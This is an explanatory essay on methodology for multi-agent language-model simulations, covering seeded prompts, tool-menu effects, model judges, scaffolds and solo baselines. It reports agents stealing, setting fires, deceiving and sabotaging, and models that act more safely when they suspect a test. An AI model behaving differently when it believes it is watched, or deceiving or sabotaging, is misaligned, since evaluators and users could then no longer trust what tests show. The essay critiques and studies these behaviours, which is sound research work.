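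These estimates come from only a few runs, and the correlation could be much higher in a town where agents rob each other or vote together. For an outcome the whole town shares, the correlation is effectively 1, so the Grok town's extinction counts as one observation even though ten agents died.

Researchers who have run only one world can't estimate the correlation, because that requires comparing worlds. The safe procedure is to summarise each run by one number, such as crimes per resident, and calculate the uncertainty from those numbers alone.

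### Prompts and menus that suggest the behaviour

Even a precisely measured rate may reflect the experimenters' instructions more than the agents' choices. Behaviour that experimenters put into prompts, roles or tools is called seeded. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, tested the effect of one such instruction. An earlier study had reported that agents believed fake news because of confirmation bias, but its prompt had told them to show that bias. When the auditors deleted the instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

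Any change to a prompt can shift the results, so the auditors also compared reworded versions of both prompts. A gap of 16 percentage points remained, down from 23. Deleting a line from the prompt is the basic control for seeding, and rewording the rest shows whether the deletion itself made the difference.

The same logic applies to causes outside the prompt. Project Sid's researchers, for example, froze the constitution but let the tax campaign continue. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that seeing a pattern doesn't identify the rule behind it. Researchers should instead change the suspected cause, measure the effect, and check that the effect holds with other models and wordings.

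Seeding is sometimes acceptable. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts selfish personalities in a study of how selfish agents share a resource. A test of strategy needs some seeding, because the agents must have known aims. The prompt should set the aim but leave the method open, as Vending-Bench Arena's instruction to run a profitable business does.

A menu of tools can also suggest what to do, and its wording has large effects. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description made models use it up to ten times as often. Renaming the tool may not be enough to control for this, because *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) reports that tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons. When the options differed only in name, their order often determined which one a model chose. In one task, four of the models picked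 the first tool on the list in 79 to 96 per cent of trials.

Renaming Emergence World's arson tool might change little if its description still mentioned revenge and chaos. A better control would give the tool a neutral name and description, such as "closes a building for four hours", and shuffle the order of the menu. Another run could omit the tool to test whether residents find some other way to shut a rival's building. The tool studies had models choose between similar tools, so we can't use them to estimate how many fires a neutral description would prevent.

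### Situations the model has read about

Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory and social science, so they may recall how a famous experiment ends. In one audit, researchers showed six recent models the instructions from published simulations and asked what each simulation was for. The models recognised the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases overall, about 84 per cent for strategic games and social dilemmas, and 25 per cent for open-ended agent societies, though the audit included only ten of those societies.

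Agents can behave differently when they recognise the theory being tested. One of the simulations tested Heider's balance theory, which holds that friendships settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, agents cited Heider in their reasoning, and 61 per cent of the time they formed balanced groups of three. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34 per cent. The second version also gave the agents more varied personalities, but when the auditors tested the changes separately, concealing the theory had the larger effect.

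*The PIMMUR Principles* lists Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape study as another set-up that models could easily recognise. The study's two starving agents may therefore have been reproducing a familiar story about scarcity. However, a model that can identify an experiment when prompted doesn't necessarily draw on that knowledge during a run.

Changing a scenario's names and story tests whether agents are recalling its surface details. A harder test is to keep the story but change the payoffs, so that the remembered answer is wrong. If GovSim's fish stocks tripled each month instead of doubling, the sustainable catch would rise from half the stock to two thirds (the largest x for which 3(h − x) ≥ h). Agents that had worked this out would catch more than half. Agents that still took half might be reciting the usual answer or being cautious.

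Recall is legitimate, as it is for a chess player who has studied openings, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle a situation nobody has written about.

### Judges that over-report

Agent societies produce more text than people can read, so researchers often have another model search it for deception, aggression or collusion. If the behaviour is rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are deceptive, and the judge catches 80 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 80 deceptive messages and 495 honest ones, so only 14 per cent of its flags will be right. (These rates are invented.)

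Logs are the best check for claims about things the software records, as in Emergence World's comparison of flagged statements with the credit ledger. They are less useful for judgements such as whether a message was manipulative. For those, people need to label a sample that includes messages the judge didn't flag, so that they can find the ones it missed.

The audit's six model judges varied in how closely they agreed with human verdicts on 33 simulations, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.24 to 0.61. They flagged 50.6 per cent of the published prompts as steering the agents too heavily, but they tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering, so the true share of steered studies may be below half.

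An easier check is to use a second judge from another company. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers chat and robot control, reports kappas of 0.85 to 0.92 between its classifier and alternatives, including one from a different model family. These values suggest that the judgments are consistent, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so two judges can both be wrong when they agree.

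### Scaffolds and solo baselines

A capable model can perform badly because of its scaffold. Tekofsky notes that an agent able to send email through a direct software connection might struggle to send it by clicking through Gmail. AI Digest retired Grok 4 from the AI Village because it couldn't work out how to call the tools. Its record in the Village doesn't show whether it could have negotiated with a venue or spotted an invented contact list.

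To test whether the scaffold is holding a model back, researchers can give the same model the same goal with different tools. If results improve sharply, the original scaffold was the limit. A success with any scaffold shows that the model can reach the goal, but failure always leaves some doubt about whether it can, because nobody can try every scaffold.

A solo baseline can also show that a group adds little, as AI Digest's results with lone agents suggested, or that an apparently social effect doesn't depend on other agents. In Zheng and colleagues' solo baseline, agents had the same briefing and number of model calls as the other agents, but spent the 30 rounds writing to themselves.

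| What the agents did between questionnaires | Mean shift in answers, first scenario | Mean shift in answers, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Wrote to themselves | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Talked to each other | 1.68 | 1.63 |

The shift is the sum of the changes on five personality traits, so even the largest shift averages only about a third of a point per trait on a five-point scale. Solo agents showed roughly three quarters of the increase seen in social agents, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant in either scenario. Much of the change apparently comes from generating text for a long time, although the paper's title emphasises social interaction.

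Comparing how an agent behaves with and without neighbours matters for any claim that it learned something from them. Before attributing Kade's thefts to the bad influence of other agents, for example, researchers would want to know how the same character behaves after 15 days alone.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents sometimes say in their reasoning that they are in a test or a simulation. On the last day of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in the AI Village that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", although its emails and websites were real. *Trilemma* (2026) put groups of five agents into situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. About a quarter of the agents running on open-weight models said they suspected they were being evaluated, and another 11 per cent treated their world as simulated without voicing that suspicion.

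An agent that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or rob a neighbour because it thinks the neighbour isn't real. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, tests would understate how often the model acts unsafely in real use.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites audits of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost nothing. This suggests that the artificial tests had overstated it. The audits changed realism and nudges together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

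The simplest control is to scan the agents' reasoning for suspicion. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a classifier that outputs yes, no or unsure, and excludes cases where a human had raised the subject. But a scan finds only suspicions that agents put into words. Comparing suspicious with unsuspicious episodes also doesn't show that suspicion caused any difference in behavior, because a strange request may make an agent both more suspicious and more careful.

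To find out what makes agents suspect a test, researchers can keep the task fixed and change only the surroundings, or run a harmless task in the same surroundings. If agents in a simulated town suspect a test during a week of shopping and diary writing, the town itself is causing the suspicion, but if they suspect one only when someone offers them a bribe, the cause is the bribe.

### Where existence proofs are enough

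AI Digest and Akkil and colleagues present their observations only as existence proofs or illustrations. *TerraLingua* goes further and argues that exploration has to come before measurement, because researchers must decide in advance what to measure, while an open-ended world is interesting because it produces things that nobody thought of counting.

One confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, such as the claim that agents with a common goal never fabricate evidence for each other. A run can also reveal a fault without showing how often it occurs. When people took the Village agents' unsolicited thank-you emails for spam, AI Digest didn't need to know the exact rate of complaints before telling the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages.

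A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but it can't support rankings, reassurance or explanations of what caused the behaviour. The builders' own conclusions sometimes go further than a single run allows. One genuine case would be enough to support Akkil and colleagues' warning that a safe model may turn unsafe in a mixed population. But their suggestion that the first week of a run predicts its ending describes a regular pattern, so it needs evidence from many runs, including any where the early signs were wrong.

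The main practical argument for publishing single runs is that full runs are expensive, but repeats don't have to start from the beginning. If Emergence World can restore a saved state, researchers could go back to the morning of Kade's first theft and run that day 15 times, then another 15 times with Flora's fires erased from the record. Thirty single days use about as much computing as two full runs. The result would apply only to that history, but it would show how often retaliation occurs with and without the provocation.
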